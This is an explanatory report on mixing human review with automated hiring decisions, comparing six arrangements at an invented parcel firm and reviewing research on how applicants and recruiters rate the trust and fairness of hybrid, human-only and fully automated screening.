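# Human-in-the-loop oversight and trust: when partial human involvement makes AI decisions less trusted

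## What counts as mixing human and automated decisions in hiring?

An automated decision has a human in the loop when a person takes part in it, reviews it, or can change it. The term covers both a recruiter who reads an algorithm's ranking before choosing whom to interview and a manager who opens a file only when a rejected applicant complains. A decision is fully automated when a system makes it and no person takes part in the individual case, and hybrid when a person and an automated system both contribute.

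Employers often add a person to an automated hiring process because they believe applicants will trust the result more, and some laws require it. A contrary argument is that a partly human, or "hybrid", process can earn less trust than a fully automated one, because it treats people inconsistently and leaves nobody clearly answerable. Testing this argument requires clear definitions, because "hybrid" covers several quite different processes and researchers measure "trust" in different ways.

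### Where the software sits in a hiring process

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruitment into five stages. A hiring manager first defines the job. Recruiters then source candidates by advertising or by approaching people directly. Screening compares the applications with the job's requirements, those who pass are interviewed, and the manager chooses who gets an offer. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) describes hiring as a series of decision points. An employer can automate one point and leave the next to people.

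The tools differ by stage. Sourcing software works much like a search engine. LinkedIn's version takes a query, a job posting or the profile of an ideal candidate and returns a ranked list of people. In interviews with recruiters in 2020, Li and colleagues found that employers screened candidates with written tests, games from which software infers traits such as how a player handles uncertainty, and one-way video interviews, in which candidates record answers to preset questions. By late 2025, the recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues were also using generative AI, such as ChatGPT, to draft job requirements, write interview scoring guides and summarise conversations with candidates.

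SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of those surveyed, 39% worked in organisations that already used AI in human resources, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. SHRM reported in April 2026 that the most common recruiting uses were writing job postings, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews.

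Surveys of hiring managers give much higher figures for AI use, but they conflict on how often AI rejects applicants without human review. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that the career site Resume Genius found nearly 80% of hiring managers use AI, but only 6% let it advance or reject candidates with limited human review. *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), from the accountants' body WICPA, reports a survey in which 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before any person reviews them. Part of the gap may come from wording. One manager might count a filter that drops everyone without a driving licence as automatic rejection, while another might see it as a rule set by a person. The SHRM figures are the safer guide to adoption, but they don't show how often a person looks at a rejected application.

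### One employer, 1,000 applicants, six arrangements

Suppose Tarn Logistics, an invented parcel company, advertises 20 posts for depot supervisors, receives 1,000 applications and plans to interview 100 people. The table shows six ways to run the process from there.

| Arrangement | Screening | Interviews and offers | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | Recruiters read all 1,000 files and invite 100 people | Managers interview 100 and choose 20 | A person, for everyone |
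| Fully automated | The system scores all 1,000 and rejects 900 | The system scores 100 recorded interviews and sends 20 offers | The system, for everyone |
| AI advises, human decides | The system scores all 1,000; recruiters open every file, see the score and decide | Managers see a system score for each of 100 interviews and choose 20 | A person, for everyone |
| Split by stage | The system rejects 900; nobody opens their files | Managers interview 100 and choose 20 | The system for 900, a person for 100 |
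| Split by case | The system invites 60 strong applicants and rejects 700 weak ones; recruiters read the 240 in between and invite 40 | The system interviews its 60 and makes 12 offers; managers interview their 40 and make 8 | The system for 760, a person for 240 |
| Automated, with override or appeal | The system rejects 900; 50 of them appeal, and recruiters reinstate 10 | The system scores 110 recorded interviews and sends 20 offers | A person on the 50 appeals, the system on everything else |

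In the human-only version, reading alone takes about 67 hours at four minutes a file. If three recruiters divide the files, they will probably not apply exactly the same standard, so human-only hiring is not perfectly consistent either.

People still set up a fully automated hiring process. At Tarn, they wrote the requirements, bought the system and set the pass mark. The process counts as fully automated because nobody takes part in deciding individual applicants' cases.

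In an advice arrangement, a human and an AI system both handle the same case. Either the system advises and a recruiter decides, or the recruiter makes a recommendation and the system decides.

In a split by stage, every applicant goes through an automated stage first, and only those who pass it reach a human one. Tarn could truthfully say that its managers make every hiring decision, but the 900 applicants its system rejected were assessed only by that system, and their experience would have been the same in the fully automated version. Recruiters can also screen the files first, with a system then scoring the interviews.

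When decisions are split by case, applicants do not all go through the same process. The system scores everyone, decides the easy cases itself, and passes the doubtful ones to a person. If two applicants score one point apart on either side of the rejection cutoff, the system rejects the lower scorer and a person judges the higher one.

In the sixth arrangement, a person gets involved only to change a decision. An applicant can start a review by appealing. An override is any change a person makes to a decision the system has already made or recommended, and a recruiter can make one unprompted, for instance after spotting a good candidate among the rejections. In either case, no person sees most of the applications.

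In practice these categories overlap, and the person who formally makes the final decision may have less influence than the table implies. The 22 American recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed believed that they held final authority. But generative AI had often shaped the job description, scoring guide and interview summary they relied on, so the researchers call it an "invisible architect". They recruited only people who already used generative AI in hiring, so the interviews show how this influence works but not how common it is. If Tarn's managers question candidates using a guide that a chatbot wrote, even the process in the table's first row is no longer purely human.

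### Trust, trustworthiness and fairness

Research on trust in hiring tools takes its main definition from older work on relationships between people in organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. An applicant to Tarn is vulnerable in this way because she hands over her work history, cannot watch the scoring, and may lose a job she deserved.

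Trustworthiness is a property of the party on the other side, the qualities that would justify trusting it. Mayer and colleagues name three:

- **Ability** is competence in a particular domain. A system may be good at checking qualifications and poor at judging how someone handles an angry driver.
- **Benevolence** is wanting to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

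A perceived lack of any one of these can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues also propose, without testing the idea, that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before anyone has evidence of benevolence. An applicant has barely begun a relationship with the employer, so on this model the employer's rules, and whether it follows them, should matter a lot to her. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, so two applicants can form the same view of Tarn's process but trust it to different degrees.

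Predictability alone does not create trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His employees can predict this, so they don't tell him anything. An automated hiring system that applies one rule to all 1,000 applicants is also predictable, but that doesn't give applicants who think the rule is bad a reason to trust it.

The definition does not fit software perfectly, because Mayer and colleagues wrote it for a party that others see as acting of its own will. In *Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support*, Kares, König and colleagues (2023) adapted it by asking about unbiasedness and transparency as signs of integrity. For benevolence, researchers consider the system's purpose and its developers' intentions. Kares and colleagues also point out that people judging a hybrid may need to trust the human, the system, and the way the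 two work together.

Procedural justice is a different idea. It is how fair people judge a decision procedure to be, apart from the outcome. (Judgements about the fairness of the outcome itself go under the name of distributive justice.) Researchers in this field treat justice as a matter of perception, as Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001) explain in *Justice at the Millennium*, and much of their work builds on six rules that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 for a procedure that people will see as fair:

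- **Consistency:** the procedure treats like cases alike, across persons and over time.
- **Bias suppression:** the deciders have no favourites and no stake in the result.
- **Accuracy:** they collect correct information and use it.
- **Correctability:** someone can put a wrong decision right.
- **Representation:** the people affected have their views taken into account.
- **Ethicality:** the procedure fits prevailing moral standards.

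An employer cannot always satisfy all six at once. Tarn's appeal route serves correctability, but it gives 50 rejected applicants a second reading that the other 850 do not get. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), describes a similar conflict in criminal sentencing, where judges need freedom to sentence the same crime differently in order to fit the punishment to the individual.

The argument against hybrids rests mainly on consistency, so its strength depends on how much people care about consistency. Tyler cites four studies of Leventhal's rules, all of which found consistency to be the main criterion; one of them found that consistency across people mattered more than consistency over time. But when Tyler interviewed 652 Chicago residents about their dealings with police and courts, consistency was not among the seven things that independently shaped their sense of fair treatment.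 Those seven included the honesty of the officials, the chance to state one's case and the chance to have errors corrected. Tyler concluded that what people mean by a fair procedure varies with the situation. Finding out how much consistency matters to job applicants therefore requires studying job applicants.

### What researchers measure, and on whom

An experimenter can measure how people respond to Tarn's process in several ways. She can ask whether they would be willing to let it decide about them, which is a measure of trust. She can also ask how fair it seems, offer a choice between two imaginary employers, or count how many people actually apply. A change in one measure may not carry over to another, which is why Kares and colleagues kept trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour separate.

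The answers will probably diverge. Mayer and colleagues define trust as willingness to take a risk, whereas behaviour is actually taking it. People also cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives, so someone who badly needs work may apply to Tarn despite distrusting it. Colquitt and colleagues note that people rate a procedure as fairer when it favours them. And a person who rejects automated hiring in a questionnaire about imaginary employers doesn't give up a wage by doing so.

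Whose trust is at issue matters just as much. Applicants are the decision subjects, the people the decision is about. Recruiters rely on the system's output and risk making a bad hire. Members of the public may never apply to Tarn, but they have views on whether companies should hire this way. Participants in the experiments by Kares and colleagues received a shortlist and had to decide how far to rely on it, as a recruiter would, so their answers are weak evidence about how a rejected applicant would feel.

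Algorithm aversion and automation bias are opposite errors in how people rely on automated systems. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human judge to an algorithm that performs as well or better. An applicant who wants a human to read her file is therefore not showing algorithm aversion if the human is the better judge. Automation bias is following a system's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to a different decision, as when a recruiter at Tarn accepts a low score for a candidate whose file plainly meets every requirement. Both applicants and recruiters can show algorithm aversion, but automation bias is mainly a danger for recruiters, because they see the output and make a decision.

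Finally, a claim that a hybrid is more or less trusted must specify whether the comparison is with full automation or with human recruiters alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants rate their trust at 5.5 out of 7 when Tarn uses only people, 4.5 when it uses a hybrid and 3.5 when it automates everything. The hybrid is then trusted one point more than full automation and one point less than human recruiters. The contrary argument needs cases in which the hybrid scores below full automation. Evidence that people prefer a human recruiter to a hybrid, however strong, does not support it. These ratings also don't measure whether the hybrid picks better supervisors, which depends on how well the 20 people Tarn hires do in the job.

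## Why might partial human involvement make a process less trusted than full automation?

Nobody seems to have published a complete argument that applicants trust partial human involvement less than full automation. The fullest statement of parts of that argument is *Rethinking human-in-the-loop for AI in hiring*, a page by Sapia.ai, which sells AI interviewing software. Sapia argues that when employers add human review to an AI hiring process, reviewers defer to the system's output, their unstructured judgement adds variation instead of correcting errors, and neither the person nor the system ends up responsible. It calls such review "performative theatre" when there are tens of thousands of candidates a year and three minutes for each. Sapia would keep people in the process, with experts writing the criteria beforehand and recruiters stepping in at chosen points, which is how its own software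 works. It does not claim that applicants would trust full automation more.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that letting people override algorithms makes decisions less accurate. At a 2018 conference covered in MIT Sloan's *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, he said that people and machines can work together "provided that machines have the last word", because people override algorithms too often and do so on biased and noisy impressions. "Noise" is his term for unwanted variation in judgements that ought to match, as when two underwriters price the same policy differently. However, Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports that a human in the loop raised the uptake of automated decisions even though it lowered their accuracy.

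In *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Kahneman said people would lose respect for the justice system if they talked more about how widely judges' sentences vary. A Los Angeles Review of Books review of *Noise*, which he wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, states that noise undermines trust and lists hiring among the affected fields. Both pieces concern human judgement in general, so they give applicants as much reason to distrust recruiters working alone as recruiters working with software. By contrast, Kaya and Bogers (2026) take the view that combining human and AI recruiting could offset the weaknesses of each.

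What follows is therefore a reconstruction, from these pieces and from research on fairness. It has five premises:

1. Like applicants get unlike treatment, because a person decides some cases and a system decides others.
2. A person with discretion brings back the favouritism and prejudice that automation was supposed to remove.
3. Keeping a person on hand suggests that the employer doubts its own system.
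4. When a person and a system both contribute, nobody clearly answers for a bad result.
5. A reviewer who barely looks at the files makes the process look like a pretence.

The conclusion follows only if these troubles are worse in a hybrid than in a fully automated process. Several of them occur in both.

### When mixing makes hiring less consistent

A simple model shows how much inconsistency a mixture can create. Take an applicant to Tarn Logistics whom the system always accepts. Recruiters differ, so a recruiter reading her file accepts her with probability *h*. Tarn sends a random share *m* of its files to recruiters and lets the system decide the rest. Her chance of acceptance is

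p = (1 − m) + mh

where 1 − m is the chance that the system gets her file, and mh is the chance that a recruiter gets it and says yes.

Now add a second applicant with an identical file, which Tarn routes and judges independently of hers. The two get different results if she gets in and he doesn't, or the other way round. Each of those has probability p(1 − p), so the chance that Tarn treats the pair differently is

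D = 2p(1 − p)

This is zero when acceptance is certain or impossible and peaks at 0.5 when acceptance and rejection are equally likely. The table gives D for an applicant recruiters usually reject and one they usually accept.

| Share of files sent to recruiters (m) | D when recruiters accept her 10% of the time | D when recruiters accept her 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully automated) | 0 | 0 |
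| 0.1 | 0.164 | 0.077 |
| 0.25 | 0.349 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.439 | 0.42 |
| 1 (human only) | 0.18 | 0.48 |

In the middle column, the system alone is perfectly consistent, and recruiters alone are fairly consistent because they reject both files in most identical pairs. When each handles half the files, the result depends mainly on whether the system or a recruiter handles the file, and nearly half of identical pairs get different decisions. The mixture becomes less consistent than recruiters alone once they handle more than a ninth of the files. In the right-hand column, inconsistency rises steadily with the human share and is highest when recruiters handle every file.

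The two columns differ because recruiters usually disagree with the system about the first applicant and usually agree with it about the second. Whenever *h* is at least 0.5, no mixture is less consistent than recruiters alone. For an applicant whom the system always rejects, mixing can make decisions less consistent than recruiters alone only if recruiters would usually have accepted her.

The effect is clearest when people override only some decisions. In Tarn's appeal arrangement, 50 of the 900 rejected applicants appeal, or one in 18. Suppose any recruiter who read a certain applicant's file would reinstate her. Full automation always rejects her and human-only hiring always accepts her, so both are consistent. With an appeal route, her result depends on whether she appeals. If applicants like her appeal at the average rate, D is 2 × 1/18 × 17/18, or about 0.10. If half of them appealed,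 it would be 0.5. The same inconsistency arises when a recruiter reinstates someone after noticing a file by chance.

A split by stage has no such lottery, because every applicant takes the same route. If the system always passes an applicant on to the recruiters, they decide her result and D is 2h(1 − h), as in human-only hiring. If the system always rejects her, D is zero. So a split by stage is never more inconsistent than recruiters alone, provided the system itself is consistent. Everyone also takes the same route when recruiters see a score and then decide every file. The consistency premise therefore applies mainly to splits by case and selective overrides.

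Even there, the random routing in the model matters. Tarn's split by case uses a file's score to determine whether it goes to a recruiter, so identical files go the same way. Near-identical files can still be treated differently at the cutoffs. If recruiters accept only 10% of applicants just below the upper cutoff, an applicant there and a near-identical one just above it get different results 90% of the time. But a fully automated process also has a pass mark, and applicants just above and just below it always get different results. The hybrid is at a clear disadvantage only when access to a recruiter depends on something arbitrary, such as the recruiter's workload that day or the applicant's willingness to complain.

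A consistent process can still be wrong. If the system wrongly rejects a good candidate every time, D is zero. The appeal route in the example is less consistent than full automation because it reverses some of the system's rejections.

### Software that scores the same CV differently

In the model, the system always gives the same verdict on the same file. Kahneman also assumed this when he told the 2018 audience that if you give an algorithm the same problem twice, "you get the same output". That is true of a fixed formula, such as one that adds points for a licence and years of experience, but it was not true of two recruitment products that the campaign group Privacy International tried out in January and February 2026.

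Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes the trial. For each of two jobs, a technologist and a legal officer, its staff set up ten identical listings on each of two platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and sent the same CV to each listing. On Talenteria, the identical legal-officer applications scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist ones between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of its ten technologist applications a 28% match, but it scored the other two differently. When the testers used a CV written by ChatGPT, Manatal's scores for identical technologist applications included 55% and 78%.

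Talenteria's AI interviewer also scored inconsistently. The testers gave it the same scripted answers across 16 sessions, and its scores for the legal-officer interviews ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. The software also did not reliably apply the pass mark of 6 that the testers set for CVs. Several technologist applications had the same failing score of 2.83, but it filed two under "reject" and left others out.

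Inconsistent scoring affects the comparison between hybrids and full automation. Two of the identical legal-officer applications fell below the pass mark. If that means an applicant with this CV had roughly an 80% chance of passing, a fully automated process that applied the mark correctly would treat identical pairs differently 32% of the time. Recruiters who agree on an applicant nine times in ten would do so 18% of the time.

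The reassurance about splits by stage also no longer holds if the system is inconsistent, because two stages that each vary a little produce more inconsistency together than either does alone. Suppose the system passes an applicant 80% of the time and recruiters then accept her 90% of the time. Her overall chance of being accepted is 72%, and D is about 0.40.

The test was small, and Privacy International used free trial versions. Talenteria replied that it had since moved to a newer AI model and changed its scoring, so some of the results might not hold for the current product. Manatal did not respond. Privacy International suggests that the software may be non-deterministic, meaning that it can return different outputs for the same input, but it could not inspect the software to check. Talenteria also said that it releases a new version about once a month. Two people who apply for the same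 job a few weeks apart may therefore face different scoring, even if each version scores consistently.

Privacy International did not give the same CVs to a panel of recruiters, so its trial can't show that people would have done better. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring*, found that human graders of candidates can differ systematically from one another, and that software can correct for some of these differences if its developers measure them during training. An employer deciding between the two arrangements would have to test its own system and its own recruiters. The first premise relies on the assumption that automation is inherently consistent, which is wrong for at least some hiring software now on sale.

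### Do people want an impartial decider?

The second premise is partly about what happens when people have discretion and partly about what applicants think of it. There is some evidence for the first part. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes research in which participants saw an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk and then gave their own. On average, they rated black defendants as riskier than the algorithm had and white defendants as less risky, which added a racial difference that the algorithm's scores did not contain.

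Removing human discretion doesn't remove every source of prejudice, because bias can also start with the software. An algorithm trained on an employer's past hiring learns whatever prejudices shaped those decisions, and an MIT Sloan article on hiring algorithms warns of an "aura of neutrality" that makes its rankings harder to challenge than a manager's opinion. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Where Humans Meet Machines*, Kahneman acknowledged that a system which accurately predicts success in a sexist organisation will penalise women, because the organisation does. The bias can then pass to the human reviewer. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied this risk by having 528 people screen résumés alongside AI models with built-in racial preferences.

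*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) reports three experiments with online participants on what applicants believe about human and AI decision-makers. In the first, 118 people imagined applying to two companies, one where an experienced HR manager made the decision and one where an AI program did. On average, they leaned towards the AI as more impartial, with a score of 4.18 on a scale from −10 for the human to +10 for the AI. Yet 77% wanted the human to decide their own case.

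Self-interest seems to be part of the reason. Participants thought they had a better chance of getting the job from the manager, and one complained that a machine would not take his or her charm into account. Human discretion appeals to people who expect to make a good impression. Nearly all of the minority who chose the AI cited its lack of bias.

In the second experiment, 369 participants chose between a human they knew was biased and an AI described as ignoring demographic characteristics, for decisions about hiring, lay-offs, university places and loans. When the human's bias favoured them, 63% chose the human, compared with only 19% when it counted against them. When they knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the AI. This last result is the best evidence for the premise, because these participants had no known advantage to protect and most still chose the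 AI.

The third experiment used a subtler approach and found a smaller effect. Claudy and colleagues asked 318 people to imagine being a retail manager whom others in the trade either respected or looked down on. Participants then chose whether the current manager or an AI would interview them and make the decision. Of those who imagined being respected, 19% chose the AI, compared with 41% of those who imagined being looked down on. Expecting prejudice made the AI more appealing, but most people still chose the human. The preference fully reversed only when the researchers told participants outright that the human was biased and the AI was not, which real applicants are rarely told.

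Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, found a clearer preference for automation in an online experiment with real money. They recruited 362 people from the University of Hamburg's laboratory pool. Most of them earned tokens through luck in a coin toss, effort in counting zeros, and talent in a reasoning puzzle. The researchers then paired them, and a third party could redistribute the tokens within each pair. In two of the experiment's five versions, participants could choose a human or an algorithm as the third party. The algorithm followed the views of 506 people from an earlier survey on fair distributions.

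Participants chose the algorithm over a human 63% of the time. To test whether fear of bias was the reason, Chugunova and Luhan had everyone pick a favourite between a painting by Klee and one by Kandinsky, a trivial difference that earlier experiments had found can lead people to favour their own group. In one version, all parties knew each other's choice, so a human decider could favour someone who had picked the same painter. Participants in that version chose the algorithm 64% of the time, and the share was almost the same whether they stood to gain or lose from favouritism, so fear of bias did not explain the preference. Here too, participants with something to protect, those who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent, were more likely to choose a human.

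Participants liked the algorithm less after seeing its decisions. Those who had experienced both a human and an algorithm as decider rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale. They most disliked decisions that mixed principles, such as sharing out what someone had earned through talent while leaving coin-toss winnings alone. Such decisions were rated 1.38 points less fair. Many participants accepted a principle they did not share, as long as the decider applied it consistently.

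That is weaker support for the consistency premise than it appears, because it concerns consistency within one decision, while the premise is about treating two similar people alike. The algorithm also mixed principles more often than the humans did, in 12% of its decisions against 5% of theirs, because it chose its verdict on each type of token separately and at random, in proportion to the survey answers. In effect, Chugunova and Luhan had built into a single algorithm the same lottery that a split by case creates.

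The law review article *Worse Than Human?* (2022) also found that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human in a range of everyday scenarios, mainly for its cost, speed and accuracy. But Claudy and colleagues and Chugunova and Luhan offered a choice between a human and an algorithm, with no hybrid option. Their results show that impartiality can lead people to prefer a machine, but not that adding a person to the machine puts them off. When Kares and colleagues did include a hybrid, participants trusted it about as much as a human and more than full automation. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, cites a study in which people judged a human and an algorithm together to be the fairest option for complex decisions.

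### What the reviewer's presence suggests

An applicant who learns that Tarn keeps a human reviewer in its process could take this as evidence that its system is poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts with even odds that the system is poor. She believes that 90% of employers with poor systems keep a reviewer and that 60% of those with good systems do. Learning that Tarn has one should raise her estimate from 50% to 60%. The third premise relies on this reasoning, which can be correct.

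Applicants may take a human reviewer as a sign that the software is unreliable, but the reviewer's presence is not evidence of that where the law requires every employer to have one. A reviewer may also correct the software's mistakes. In Privacy International's trial, a question on Talenteria asked which programming languages a candidate knew. The test answer listed Rust, C++, Python and others, and the software gave it one star out of four and marked it "No match", partly because it lacked Java and C#. A technical recruiter would probably have seen a capable programmer. An applicant who has met that sort of error may take a reviewer as a sign that the employer knows its software makes mistakes and has done something about it. Whether applicants more often see a reviewer this way or as a warning about the software is an empirical question.

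### Who answers for a rejection

Suppose Tarn's system gives a well-qualified applicant a low score, a recruiter glances at the file and confirms it, and the applicant complains. The recruiter can point to the score, and Tarn can say that a trained person reviewed the case. The software company can answer, as Talenteria did to Privacy International, that its product is not meant to be the sole basis for rejecting anyone and that employers remain responsible. Each answer may be true, but nobody accepts responsibility for the mistake, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

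People may also blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the technology's reputation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes the related design point that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control. At the time of Privacy International's trial, recruiters using either platform could not change a score that looked wrong. On Talenteria, they could move the candidate to the "accept" folder, but the next recruiter would still see the low score. Talenteria says that recruiters can now override its match scores.

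Lawyers have made the same criticism of policy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for something an algorithm does badly, as if the strengths of the two would simply combine. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to consider the whole system, including what the person is there to do. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticizes European law for entitling people to human intervention without guidance on how to judge the quality of the review.

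Full automation is better for an applicant who mainly wants someone to blame. If no recruiter touched the file, Tarn cannot blame one, and the responsibility belongs to the company that chose the system and set the pass mark. An applicant who wants an explanation or a correction may prefer a hybrid, so long as the person in it has the power to change the result. Privacy International found that both platforms produced summaries of each candidate, but neither showed how it turned the text of a CV into a number. Recruiters may disagree with each other, but they can at least give their reasons.

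The last premise is about honesty. If Tarn tells applicants that a person reviews every application, and they learn that the person approves hundreds of scores in an afternoon, they have reason to doubt Tarn's integrity as well as its software. An employer that openly automates everything has made no such claim. The effect on trust depends on whether applicants find out. Until they do, a token reviewer may raise trust more than the process deserves. An employer can keep the reviewer and avoid this problem by accurately describing what the reviewer does. In the split by stage, Tarn's claim that its managers make every hiring decision would be literally true but would still not describe their role accurately.

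## How do people rate hybrid hiring against fully automated hiring?

Between 2022 and 2026, five research teams published comparisons of hybrid and fully automated hiring, and in every comparison people rated the hybrid higher on average. If partial human involvement undermined trust, they should have rated it lower. The teams disagree about how much higher the hybrid is rated, and about whether it is rated as highly as a human recruiter working alone.

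### Ratings by people who receive a shortlist

Kares and colleagues asked 170 people to imagine managing human resources at a company with 103 applicants for a job, 52 men and 51 women. Each participant received a shortlist of 12 applicants, with photographs and short profiles. The list came from a human-resources employee, an automated system, or the two working together. Some lists had equal numbers of men and women, and others had mostly men. Participants first accepted or rejected the list, then rated how much they trusted its source on a scale from 1 to 5.

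In a second experiment, 154 people did the same for a list of employees who might receive a bonus. Kares and colleagues expected this task to favour the automated system, because a company can award bonuses by a few clear rules. The table shows average trust in each condition, calculated from their regression results.

| Source of the list | Hiring, balanced list | Hiring, mostly male list | Bonuses, balanced list | Bonuses, mostly male list |
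|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.92 | 2.46 | 3.35 | 2.80 |
| Hybrid | 2.93 | 2.52 | 3.45 | 3.06 |
| Automated | 2.20 | 1.94 | 2.80 | 2.38 |

Participants trusted the hybrid more than the automated system in both tasks, by 0.73 standard deviations for hiring and 0.71 for bonuses. Ratings of trustworthiness differed less, by 0.46 for hiring and 0.49 for bonuses. These figures are Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

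The hybrid and the human scored almost the same. But each group had only 49 to 62 people, so the experiments could easily have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

Kares and colleagues also asked the hybrid group to rate the employee and the system separately. This helps to test the idea that a human reviewer makes people suspect the software. If it did, participants would have trusted the system in the hybrid less than other participants trusted a system working alone. Trust in the system differed by only 0.02 standard deviations for hiring and 0.21 for bonuses, and chance could explain either gap. Participants also didn't think less of the employee for needing software. Kares and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the system as the employee's tool.

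A mostly male list lowered trust in the hybrid by about 0.4 points in each of the two tasks. Trust in the human fell by 0.46 and 0.55 points, and trust in the system by 0.26 and 0.42. The differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. The experiments therefore did not clearly show what Kares and colleagues had thought might happen, which was that people would lose the most trust in the hybrid because neither the person nor the software had caught the bias.

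Trust made little difference to whether participants accepted a list. In the hiring task, they accepted 65% of the human's lists, 63% of the hybrid's and 61% of the system's. In the bonus task, they accepted the system's lists most often (78%) and the hybrid's least often (70%). Chance could explain the differences in both tasks. Every candidate on the hiring lists met the job requirements and participants could read the profiles, so they could judge a list without relying on its source.

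These participants were not applicants, and nearly two-thirds of those in the hiring task were psychology students. The description of the hybrid did not specify who made the final decision or whether every applicant went through the same steps.

A single biased list may also not be enough to change people's opinion of its source. Langer, König and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 121 people twelve successive shortlists, either all from a human colleague or all from an automated system. Lists five to eight contained mostly men. Before the ninth list, participants received an apology and were told that the problem was solved.

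Participants initially trusted the colleague more than the system, which they thought was less able but also less biased. The mostly male lists then damaged trust in the colleague more, and participants ended up rating the colleague as less trustworthy than the system. The apology restored more trust in the colleague than in the system. Participants accepted the mostly male lists about equally often, 27% of the time from the colleague and 28% from the system.

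Langer and colleagues did not include a hybrid. If people blame a biased hybrid the way they blame a biased person, they could trust it more than an automated system at first, then lose that extra trust once the bias becomes obvious. Kares and colleagues saw no sign of this after one list, but they did not ask people to rate a hybrid after several lists.

Langer and colleagues also warned some participants at the start that the system usually did good work but could make errors. This warning pointed to the software's flaws more directly than a reviewer's presence would, but it did not lower initial trust in the system. Biased lists did seem to reduce trust more among participants who had been warned. However, this difference mostly disappeared when the researchers included the people they had excluded for misremembering details of the task.

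### Ratings by applicants

Three teams put participants in the applicant's position. *In Algorithms We Trust?* (Moritz, Witte and Gier-Reinartz, 2024) reports the most favourable result for hybrids. The 416 participants in its online experiment trusted a process with a human in the loop more than either an automated decision or a human deciding alone.

Moritz and colleagues proposed that automated decisions seem untrustworthy because they lack "social presence", the sense of dealing with another person. Participants who felt more social presence reported more trust. But social presence did not differ significantly between the three kinds of decision, so it probably doesn't explain why participants preferred the hybrid. That preference needs to be replicated, because the paper is listed as not peer reviewed and none of the other four teams found a clear advantage for a hybrid over a human.

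In *Allying with AI?*, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments, one with undergraduates and one with members of an online research panel, in which participants read descriptions of different selection systems. According to Kares and colleagues, participants judged the hybrid procedure about as fair as the human one and fairer than the fully automated one. Kares and colleagues add that reactions can depend on how familiar people are with the technology, so some people may rate a hybrid less favorably than the average suggests.

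Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues (2023), in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, found a much smaller benefit from adding a person. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine applying for a job that suited them. The 249 who passed the attention checks rated the fairness of the process from 0 to 10:

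- When the hiring manager screened the résumés, the average rating was 7.95.
- When the manager had an algorithm's assistance, it was 4.97.
- When the algorithm selected people without the manager, it was 3.79.

Adding the manager to the automated process therefore closed only about 28% of the gap between full automation and a human. The hybrid scored about 0.4 standard deviations above full automation and 1.2 below the human. This is discouraging for an employer that hopes a hybrid will seem as fair as human hiring. However, it is not evidence that partial human involvement lowers ratings, because the hybrid still scored above full automation.

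Several differences could explain why Lavanchy and colleagues placed the hybrid so much lower than Kares and colleagues did. Participants in the Lavanchy study were applicants rather than managers, and they rated fairness rather than trust. The hybrid was also described vaguely, so participants may have pictured different things. "Assisted by a computer algorithm" suggests that the algorithm advises a human, but Lavanchy and colleagues also describe this version as a human choosing from a list that the algorithm drew up, which divides the work by stage. Ratings of the hybrid varied more than ratings of the human (standard deviations of 3.01 and 1.85), although ratings of full automation varied almost as much as those of the hybrid (2.77).

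In three further experiments without a hybrid, Lavanchy and colleagues looked at why people find algorithms unfair. Unwelcome results did not fully explain it. Among participants who learned that they had made the shortlist, those chosen by a human rated the process at 7.30, compared with 5.11 for those chosen by an algorithm.

A better explanation was that people doubted an algorithm could see what was special about them. In an experiment with 282 participants, this doubt accounted for 48% of the gap in fairness ratings between the human and the algorithm, or 31% under a more cautious method. When participants were told that the recruiter or the algorithm was good at understanding the nuances of a résumé, the algorithm's rating improved relative to the human's, but the change fell just short of statistical significance.

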